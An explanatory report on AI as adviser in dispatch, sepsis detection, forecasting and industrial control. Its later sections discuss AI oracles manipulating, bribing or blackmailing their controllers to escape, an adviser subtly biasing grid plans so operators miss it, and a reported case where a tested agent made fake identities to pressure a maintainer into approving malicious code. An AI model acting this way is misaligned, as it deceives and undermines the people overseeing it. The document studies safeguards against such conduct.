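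This is a narrow and sensible use of the technology, and the district calls it a success after two years. But the caller makes the final decision on such a call, with less information than anyone at the centre. A driver who sees a second collision 150 metres from the first may say "yes" in good faith and hang up. The centre would keep a recording that helps detectives later, but it wouldn't send an ambulance in response to the call.

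At the second step, Sumter County in Florida uses an AI system to transcribe and summarise every 911 call. Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* reports that the system can also flag keywords such as "shooting", so the centre can send help while the operator is still asking questions. Errors at this step carry over into later steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found one system whose speech software got 42% of words wrong. Training on emergency speech cut the error rate on simulated French calls from about 25% to 16%. Accents, distress and background noise, all common in emergency calls, can make transcription worse.

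The evidence for the last two steps comes mainly from models and simulations. In one of the reviewed models, using better predictions of ambulance arrival times to decide when to send a defibrillator by drone cut the median response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes. In another study, a system built on language models gave advice that physicians judged appropriate in 91% of simulated cases. Inappropriate advice in the other 9% would be a serious problem on a real emergency line.

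### The Copenhagen trial

Cardiac arrest is well suited to alerts because the caller can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives, but only if the dispatcher recognises the arrest. Up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised in the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

Copenhagen's detector transcribes the call and passes the text to a classifier. For each second of conversation, it estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far, and it raises an alert once the estimate crosses a threshold. It gives no reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so the dispatcher can't tell which words triggered the alert.

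Blomberg and colleagues tested the model on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Whenever it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, software randomly showed or suppressed the alert. The dispatchers, all nurses or paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once. The researchers then used a national registry to identify the patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest, and analysed those 654 calls.

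Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1% of these cardiac arrests, and those who did not see them recognised 90.5%. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (*p* = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of cases with alerts and 61.9% without, also no clear difference.

Yet across the 169,049 calls it processed, the model itself detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Its specificity was 97.4%, but because cardiac arrests made up 0.7% of the calls, only 17.8% of the calls it flagged were cardiac arrests. When dispatchers suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

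Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and they recommend more training and a more specific model. Low precision probably did make the alerts easier to ignore. But the trial's figures suggest that the model also mostly detected the cardiac arrests that dispatchers found easy to recognise, which training would not fix. Without seeing any alerts, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, compared with 77.5% of all cardiac arrests, although the two sets of calls aren't strictly comparable because the trial left out some kinds of call. The alerts could therefore have improved recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10, so it can't rule out a small benefit.

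If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but also sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. A city with spare ambulances might accept this, but elsewhere some of the extra responses would delay help for another patient.

Later studies of such detectors have found similar performance. Lee and colleagues cite a Danish analysis in which the software had 84.5% sensitivity and 17.1% precision, and a Swedish one in which it recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. They judge both studies to be at high risk of bias. In the Danish analysis, the software tended to miss a cardiac arrest when the caller described the symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language.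 These problems would also mislead a dispatcher, which fits the overlap in the trial.

### A ranking instead of an alarm

Up to August 2026, Lee and colleagues found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency call-taking or dispatch. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested software for situations in which at least two patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free. The trial ran in two Swedish regions from 2021 to 2024 and covered 1,245 such situations, all with patients a nurse had already judged low priority.

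The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on her screen and pressed a button. The software used each patient's age, call type, answers to the nurse's questions and the nurse's notes to predict four outcomes, such as an abnormal first examination by the ambulance crew or admission to hospital. It then combined the predictions into one weighted risk score. In about half of situations, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest score. The dispatcher still consulted the nurses and made the decision herself.

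The researchers judged which patient was sickest using a standard score based on the ambulance crew's first measurements of pulse, breathing and other vital signs. The first free ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations with the software and 62.5% without it. Picking a patient at random would have been correct in 55.7% of situations, because ties counted as correct. The software therefore nearly doubled the dispatchers' small margin over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points.

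The result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed in the procedure for filling in missing measurements could change whether it is significant. They stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations so that the work could go into a doctoral thesis. The group with the software also had more situations than expected by chance, perhaps because some dispatchers pressed the button again when they got no answer. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

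Dispatchers followed this software far more readily than Copenhagen's dispatchers followed their alerts, sending the ambulance to the marked patient 80.9% of the time. One likely reason is that dispatchers consulted the software when they already had to choose a patient, whereas the cardiac arrest alerts interrupted a conversation and were usually wrong. Dispatchers made less use of the colour indicating the model's confidence. The top-scoring patient was the sickest in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers complied at almost the same rate in both.

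### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. Hospital software already holds the laboratory results and vital signs that point to sepsis, so many hospitals use it to monitor patients for the condition.

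The most widely used sepsis model in the US comes from Epic, an electronic health records company. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random scores would have a 50% chance. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

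Even that overstates how useful the alerts were, because staff had often begun treatment already. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays it flagged. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, argues that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis instead of the patient's physiology. Alerts based on doctors' own orders give those doctors little new information. The commentary reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 53% once the evaluation used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

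According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's contrary analysis used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and was not wrong. Results also vary between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83 for the same version of the model.

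The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, has a better record. At five hospitals it detected 82% of sepsis cases, and staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert, which delays alerts somewhat but spares staff many false alarms. The system also accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis.

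| | Epic, version 1 | TREWS | Epic, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 33% | 82% | 60%, fixed for the comparison |
| Alert precision | 12% | 38% of evaluated alerts | 13–26% |
| Alerts per 100 hospital stays | 18 | About 7 | About 5–19 |
| Staff response | 13% of alerts acknowledged at one health system in 2023 | 89% evaluated, 73% within three hours | Not measured |
| Mortality | Not measured | 18.7% lower after prompt confirmation | Not measured |

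The columns use different standards for what counts as sepsis. For Epic's model, researchers applied a definition of sepsis to the records afterwards, while the TREWS figure depends on the judgment of clinicians who had just seen an alert and may have been inclined to agree with it. The difference in response is harder to attribute to these standards. Staff evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, so they evidently expected to learn something from them.

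### Why the TREWS result does not prove causation

Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study of the system's effect on patients in 2022. Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. For example, if 20 in 100 patients died after later responses, about 16 in 100 would die after prompt ones.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without the system. It compares fast responses with slow ones, and patients weren't randomly assigned to either. A ward with too few nurses might confirm alerts late and also give worse care in other ways, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes. Patients with unusual symptoms might get a late confirmation because their sepsis was hard to recognise, and they might be harder to treat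 for the same reason. If staff responded fastest to the sickest patients, who were the most likely to die, the comparison could instead understate the benefit of a fast response.

The researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could and describe the result as an association. They could adjust only for what the records contain, and records seldom show how overwhelmed a team was at the time. Some later accounts are less careful, including the October 2026 commentary, which calls the study a trial.

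*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. When staff had AI alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. The randomised design makes this good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, although faster antibiotics do not necessarily mean that more patients survive. Only three of the 11 studies in the review went beyond the accuracy of predictions to examine patient outcomes.

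### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old model at every site.

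Precision is still low. When the threshold was set so that the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had the condition. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so it can raise many alerts about one patient. If every alert is counted, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

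The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis before they had a blood count, because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If the model flagged 60% of the rest, it alerted staff to only about 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients. A doctor who takes the absence of an alert to mean a patient doesn't have sepsis would be wrong about more than half of these patients.

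### Physical effects without physical action

None of these systems operates equipment or gives drugs, unlike automated insulin delivery, which changes a dose by itself. But the Swedish software affected where ambulances went. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the patient with the highest score in 54.0% of situations without the ranking and in 80.9% with it, so the display changed who got the first ambulance in at least a quarter of situations. The typical patient in the trial waited about 45 minutes for an ambulance.

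This is a problem for the first premise of the case for advisory-only roles, that serious physical harm requires actuation. The premise is still literally true, since an ambulance moves only when a crew drives it, but the crew will drive it somewhere regardless, and the score helps decide where. A water plant can contain an AI by relying on a safe default, because the pump holds yesterday's dose if nobody approves a new one. A dispatcher with one ambulance and two patients has no safe default, because someone waits whatever she does.

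The ranking also redirected at least 27 in every 100 ambulances, but the share that went to the sickest patient rose by only about six percentage points. Many of the other changes must have been between patients who were equally ill, and some must have been mistakes, which the correct changes outweighed. A software fault, or an attacker who altered the scores, could redirect ambulances in the same way with none of the benefit. The nurses whom the dispatcher consults would probably object if the ranking put a patient with a sprained ankle first, but they would be much less likely to notice if it put two elderly patients with a fever in the wrong order.

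Allowing the AI only to raise a patient's priority, and never to lower it, is a safe restriction only while ambulances are plentiful. When two patients need the same ambulance, raising one patient's priority lowers the other's. The Swedish trial limited the possible harm in another way, by including only low-priority patients. The dispatch centres also usually kept an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls, so a bad score could delay someone but was unlikely to take the last ambulance from a patient in cardiac arrest. The trial's safety committee reported no incidents, but it also monitored the model for decline and had it retrained once, early on, when performance seemed at risk.

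Missing alerts are harder to contain than false ones because an approval step lets a person question a false alert but does nothing when no alert appears. In Copenhagen, the detector processed only about 75% of calls because its servers were too small. The dispatchers in the trial couldn't tell whether it was working on a given call, so they had good reason to keep listening for themselves. A centre that relied on the detector would have lost its protection on about a quarter of calls without noticing. The British mammogram readers found fewer cancers when their AI flagged nothing, which suggests that even experts develop this kind of reliance.

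Managers also hear much more about false alerts than about missed emergencies. Staff complain about false alerts, and anyone can count them, but a missed cardiac arrest looks like an ordinary call until someone compares the records with what happened to the patient. Copenhagen's researchers could make that comparison because Denmark has a national registry. A call centre without one will be tempted to raise the threshold until the complaints stop, and it won't see how many more emergencies it misses as a result. It could instead follow up a random sample of calls that raised no alert, including those that an AI assistant closed on the non-emergency line. Because missed emergencies are rare, the sample would have to be large, and checking it would take much of the staff time that the AI had saved.

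## Whether an AI can steer events through advice alone

The Swedish ranking software changed which patient got the first ambulance, though nobody thinks it has goals. A far more capable adviser might change such outcomes on purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly isolated AI can affect the world through its answers, and that a skilled one might trick, bribe or blackmail its controllers into giving it more control. The person between the AI and the equipment would then no longer be a barrier, because the AI would be acting through her.

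Advice can lead people into harm in three ways. Suppose an AI forecasts fuel shortages at filling stations for an energy ministry. It might misread the stock records and defend its wrong forecast so convincingly that officials believe it. It might predict a shortage that happens because drivers hear the forecast and rush to buy fuel. Or, if it has its own aims or an attacker controls it, it might choose its words to make officials do something they would otherwise refuse to do. Better records would prevent the mistake but not the rush, which even an honest and accurate AI can cause. Fact-checking may not expose manipulation, because a manipulator can mislead officials by choosing which true statements to tell them.

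### Forecasts that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself. Traffic forecasts can do this, since drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it. Other forecasts fulfil themselves. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it.

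In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Let *ŷ* be the forecast and *R(ŷ)* the outcome after people hear it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if *ŷ = R(ŷ)*. If *R* has no jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal line *y = ŷ* at least once, so at least one correct forecast exists. There may be several, and the fuel example has three.

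Suppose a region's million cars burn 4 million litres of fuel a day, and its filling stations hold 10 million. The cars have 50-litre tanks that are half full on average. If every driver fills up at once, they need 25 million litres, and the pumps run dry even though deliveries are normal. Suppose also that the risk of a shortage in a given week is 5% when people buy as usual and 90% when everyone rushes. Drivers ignore a forecast risk of 20% or less, and all of them rush if the forecast is 60% or more. Between those two forecasts, the actual risk rises linearly from 5% to 90%.

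| Published risk | What drivers do | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Buy as usual | 5% |
| 30% | Some fill up early | 26% |
| 33% | Slightly more fill up early | 33% |
| 35% | More again | 37% |
| 60% | Everyone rushes | 90% |
| 90% | Everyone rushes | 90% |

If the ministry announces a 5% or a 90% risk of shortages, the announcement itself makes the forecast accurate. An auditor who compared many such announcements with what happened would find either forecast perfectly calibrated, because shortages would follow as often as it stated. Calibration therefore gives no reason to prefer the forecast that leads to a quiet week over the one that leads to empty pumps.

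The Brier score, a stricter measure of accuracy, gives a better score to the 5% forecast of a fuel shortage than to the 90% one, but only because a quiet week is easier to predict. It averages the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0, so lower is better. If announcing a forecast *p* makes the probability of a shortage equal *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% one. If panic buying emptied the pumps 95% of the time, a 95% forecast would tie with the 5% one. If it emptied them 97% of the time, the AI would get a better score by announcing a 97% chance of a shortage.

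Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever model people use. In their framework, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it, releasing a model with parameters *θ* produces its own distribution of data, *D(θ)*, and the model's error on that distribution is its performative risk:

*PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))*

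Because *θ* appears twice, there are two ways to make the error small. The model can predict the present world well, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can push the world into a state that is easier to predict, which they call steering. Training a model once on old records does not reward steering, but training that rewards accuracy on the outcomes the model's own forecasts cause may produce steering that nobody intended.

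Retraining can also move a forecast a long way without any such reward. Suppose the ministry starts at 35% and keeps replacing its forecast with the frequency of shortages that followed the last one. The forecast rises to 37%, 41%, 49%, 67% and finally 90%, where it stays. If the ministry starts five points lower, at 30%, the forecast falls to 26%, 18% and 5%, and the region probably avoids a shortage.

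Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point if the model's influence on the data is small enough. In this example, their condition requires the actual risk to rise by less than one point for each point added to the forecast, but between 20% and 60% it rises by more than two. For stronger influence, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, with suitable adjustments to the training, even a weak factor in the outcomes that doesn't depend on the model can determine where retraining ends up. That is reassuring about drift, but a stable forecast isn't necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the new data never contradict the model, and the 90% forecast is one of these points.

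Stricter calibration tests don't help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass very strict tests on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that a rule chosen for accuracy ignores how good the outcomes are, so somebody has to add a preference for full pumps. But if the ministry builds that preference into the AI, the AI has an incentive to understate a real 25% risk to keep drivers calm. It seems safer for the AI to report the whole table of possible announcements and the risk that would follow each, and for the ministry to choose among them. This requires a decent estimate of how drivers react, which may be the hardest part to get.

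Forecasts of problems in a control room should usually turn out wrong, because staff act on them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about any AI that identifies future risks. TenneT's operators, for example, switch lines to prevent a predicted overload. The record then shows a warning with no overload after it, and a model retrained on such records may learn that those hours are safe. A utility can avoid this by logging what staff did after each warning, so that engineers don't count a prevented overload as a false alarm.

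### The first oracle safeguards

The fuel forecaster could cause harm without any aims of its own, but the oracle in *Thinking inside the box* may have hostile aims. LessWrong's summary of the paper includes the four safeguards below. Each depends on something a utility would find hard to verify.

| Safeguard | What it assumes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | The AI's computer has no hidden connections | People still read the answers |
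| Asking only safe questions | People can tell beforehand which answers could do harm | Useful questions, such as the fuel forecast, may be unsafe |
| Precautions against social engineering, the manipulation of staff into breaking rules | Staff keep to the rules whatever the AI tells them | The AI may find an argument that nobody prepared for |
| Utility indifference, an adjustment to the AI's goals so that it gains nothing by preventing an event such as its own shutdown | Engineers can write those goals down exactly | Nobody can do this for a large language model |

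*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the 2012 paper's conclusion that isolation offers little guarantee if the oracle's aims conflict with its users'. Isolation still stops the AI from operating a pump directly, so it is worth having at a water plant.

### An oracle that gains nothing from being read

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate people. They assume the worst about it, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get it released. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

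1. Someone asks about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as the litres of fuel in a depot on Friday.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. With a small probability, the system erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic scorer then waits until Friday, measures *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

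The oracle's reward for giving answer *o* about a quantity *F* is *I × S(F, o)*, where *I* is 1 if the system erases the answer before anyone reads it and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, such as −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when the oracle states the value it actually expects. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what *F* would be if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because people see answers only when the reward is zero.

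If asked about the fuel shortage, such an oracle would answer 5%, the risk when drivers have heard no forecast. This settles the choice between two forecasts that would each come true if announced. It also suits a monitoring system, because an operator wants to know what will happen to a line if she doesn't act on the warning.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network would have had to predict 10.5 to be correct, and that figure would have come true only because investors believed it. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not on those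 that investors saw.

The design has several drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so a plant that asked for eight forecasts a day and erased 1% of them would collect about 29 scored answers a year. Staff must manage without the erased forecast and must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle could then take the second's answer into account. The oracle must also be unable to influence the automatic scorer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the AI's planning model, which avoids withholding real answers but relies more heavily on that model.

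Withholding answers is less exotic than it sounds, since the Copenhagen trial did the same with cardiac arrest alerts.

A more serious limitation is that the design suits forecasts better than recommendations. If the system erases a recommended chlorine dose, nobody tries it, so there is no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a medical treatment, where the oracle's answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. At a water plant, that would mean applying a dose that no operator had seen, which would give the AI the direct control that the plant wanted to withhold.

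Their other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can handle recommendations because people do read its answers. It may choose only from a list that people have already judged safe, and its reward depends on a single answer, so it can't gain from a series of individually harmless answers. TenneT's fixed shortlist of grid plans is similar, though TenneT adopted it to reduce operators' work. A list of 32 plans limits each answer to five bits of information. If two such oracles each answer half of the same question, their safe answers could still combine into a dangerous one.

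The list has to contain only safe options, and someone has to judge their safety without the AI. Even then, an adviser with bad aims could pick the worst plan on the list every day. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions where naming an outcome makes it likely, which rules out asking a low-bandwidth oracle about the fuel shortage.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Both of those designs are meant to keep the oracle's goals, if it has any, from doing harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, would rather build an adviser with no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. Removing any one of these, they say, would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design removes the goals and greatly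 restricts the ways to affect the world.

A Scientist AI has a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits. The inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and gives the probability of *Y*, averaged over those theories. For a water plant, *X* might be the sensor record with a proposed dose, and *Y* the statement "the residual stays within limits until noon". The operator would get a probability, such as 97%, and decide whether to use the dose.

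The design also separates what is true from what someone wrote. If a valve is listed as closed in a maintenance log, the AI treats the entry as evidence with several possible causes, including a technician's mistake, and estimates whether the valve is actually closed. A language model trained to continue text does not have this separation built in.

The safety argument assumes that each question has one correct probability, so training leaves the AI no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. Performative forecasts, which influence the outcomes they predict, break this assumption. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a purely predictive AI might in effect choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies. Like Armstrong and O'Rourke, they propose asking the AI about a world in which its answer has no influence. However, if that imagined world contradicts the training data, the probability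 is undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective. A second copy of the AI would therefore check whether releasing an answer could cause harm.

The paper also considers whether a hidden agenda could persist in the AI's theories. A theory with goals needs a longer description, and each extra bit halves its prior probability, so 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely before any data are considered. This argument is reasonable for an ideal version of the system, but a real one would use a neural network with limited computing power that only approximates the correct probabilities. The paper calls for more research on whether agency could still emerge in that case.

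Users could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what would achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding the results back in. An advisory system at a water plant already works somewhat like this. It gets new readings, recommends a dose, and later gets readings that reflect that dose. Bengio and colleagues want each query to start without memory of earlier ones, but the plant's own records supply that memory. The operator's judgement is the main thing separating this loop from an agent, and the design was supposed to make that judgement less critical.

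The 2025 paper on Scientist AI presents a research plan and doesn't report a working system. As a more modest first step, it proposes adapting an existing model into a guardrail that estimates the risk of an action. A utility could use such a guardrail to screen another AI's recommendations.

### How persuasive AI is now

These designs would matter little if AI were bad at persuading people. The best evidence on AI's persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated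 their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for all but the random members of the public. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved opinion compared with the control and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
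|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

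The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims correlated closely with the persuasive effect.

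Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and how much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much was actually false. This is worrying even if an adviser has no aims of its own, because a long, detailed explanation of a wrong answer may be as persuasive as an explanation of a right one.

The AI's effects also faded over time. Its effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up a median of 10 months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, but it is less relevant to utilities, because an operator has to stay persuaded only long enough to open a valve.

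### An operator with her own instruments

A sceptic can fairly object that choosing a chlorine dose is very different from forming an opinion on British policy. The participants in the experiments were members of the public with nothing at stake and no instrument that could show they were wrong. The AI was also instructed to persuade them. An operator can test the water, knows yesterday's dose and is responsible for the result, and most utility software gives her a number rather than a conversation. On this view, an AI is very unlikely to talk a trained operator into a tenfold overdose, because she would trust her own gauge over its advice.

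The only comparable real case so far gives the sceptic some support. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent it was testing on a cybersecurity task in July 2026 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Like the operator, the maintainer could inspect the thing itself, in this case the code. But one refusal can't establish how often such attempts would succeed, and AISI warned that in several cases the margin of safety had depended on human vigilance.

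Expertise probably helps less than instruments do. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how well experts resist persuasion in general, but they give no sign that knowing somewhat more makes people immune. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were experts, and nobody was trying to persuade them.

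Instruments protect an operator only when they measure what the advice is about. A gauge can show how much chlorine is in the water now, but not whether a storm will arrive tomorrow or whether a 40-step plan to restore power will leave the grid unstable at step 31. A manipulative adviser might escape an operator's notice if it kept every chlorine dose within 5% of her own estimate, but it would do little harm. On a power grid, it might always favour plans that keep line loading low but leave voltages close to their limits, and an operator who compares plans by line loading wouldn't notice.

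One simple precaution is for a utility to require advice in a fixed format, with a few figures and a short reason, which removes most of the volume that made the AI persuasive. This only reduces the problem, because the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater when its messages were short and slow. Staff can also check a forecast against a separate model, and engineers can review past recommendations for a consistent bias that no single recommendation would reveal.

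No one has yet tested a persuasive AI on professional operators with working instruments, so the sceptic may be right that advice alone wouldn't steer them. The concern about steering is stronger for people who have no instruments to consult. For example, a manager who asks the plant's AI whether the AI should control the pump directly can't check the answer against a gauge.

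## Why advisory systems are given control, and what withholding it costs

Google gave an AI control of the cooling in its data centres after the operators themselves asked whether it could take over. They had found carrying out its advice too much work.

### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove heat from their servers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on the centres' past sensor readings to predict the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy used by its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting would not break an operating limit. In a test at one working data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, which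 reduced the building's overall energy overhead by 15%.

At that stage the operators vetted the recommendations and made the changes. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that operators had learned from the advice, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines, but that following it took too much effort and supervision. The newer system reads thousands of sensors and chooses new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spent two minutes on each decision would need nearly 10 hours a day.

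When direct control began, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% below. These figures can't be compared with the 40% from 2016, because that came from a test at a single site and Google restricted the controlling AI to a narrower range of settings. The rise from 12% to 30% doesn't measure the value of direct control either. Gamble and Gao attribute it to additional training data, and an advisory system would also have gathered more data over those months. Nobody outside the company checked the savings, and neither account compares control with advice at the same site. The operators' reason for wanting direct control is therefore much better documented than its benefit.

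Google added eight safety mechanisms. The AI discards actions it has little confidence in and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. Software continuously monitors the plant for breaches and keeps the AI in constant contact with the equipment. If the AI breaks a limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a jolt. The old rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

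These measures work well against mistakes that cross a limit. They do much less about poor choices within the limits, which now reach the equipment before anyone has reviewed them. The AI also runs in the cloud, so an intruder who took it over would have a route to the chillers that did not exist when staff entered every change by hand, and only the local checks would restrict what the intruder could do.

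### Later industrial cases

DeepMind and Google next tried a similar system for cooling a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) alternated daily between the AI and each building's ordinary rule-based controller for three months. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the complex, with similar comfort for the occupants. This is better evidence than Google's own before-and-after figures, but it compares AI control with fixed rules, so it still doesn't show how much of the saving would have been lost if people had carried out the AI's suggestions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

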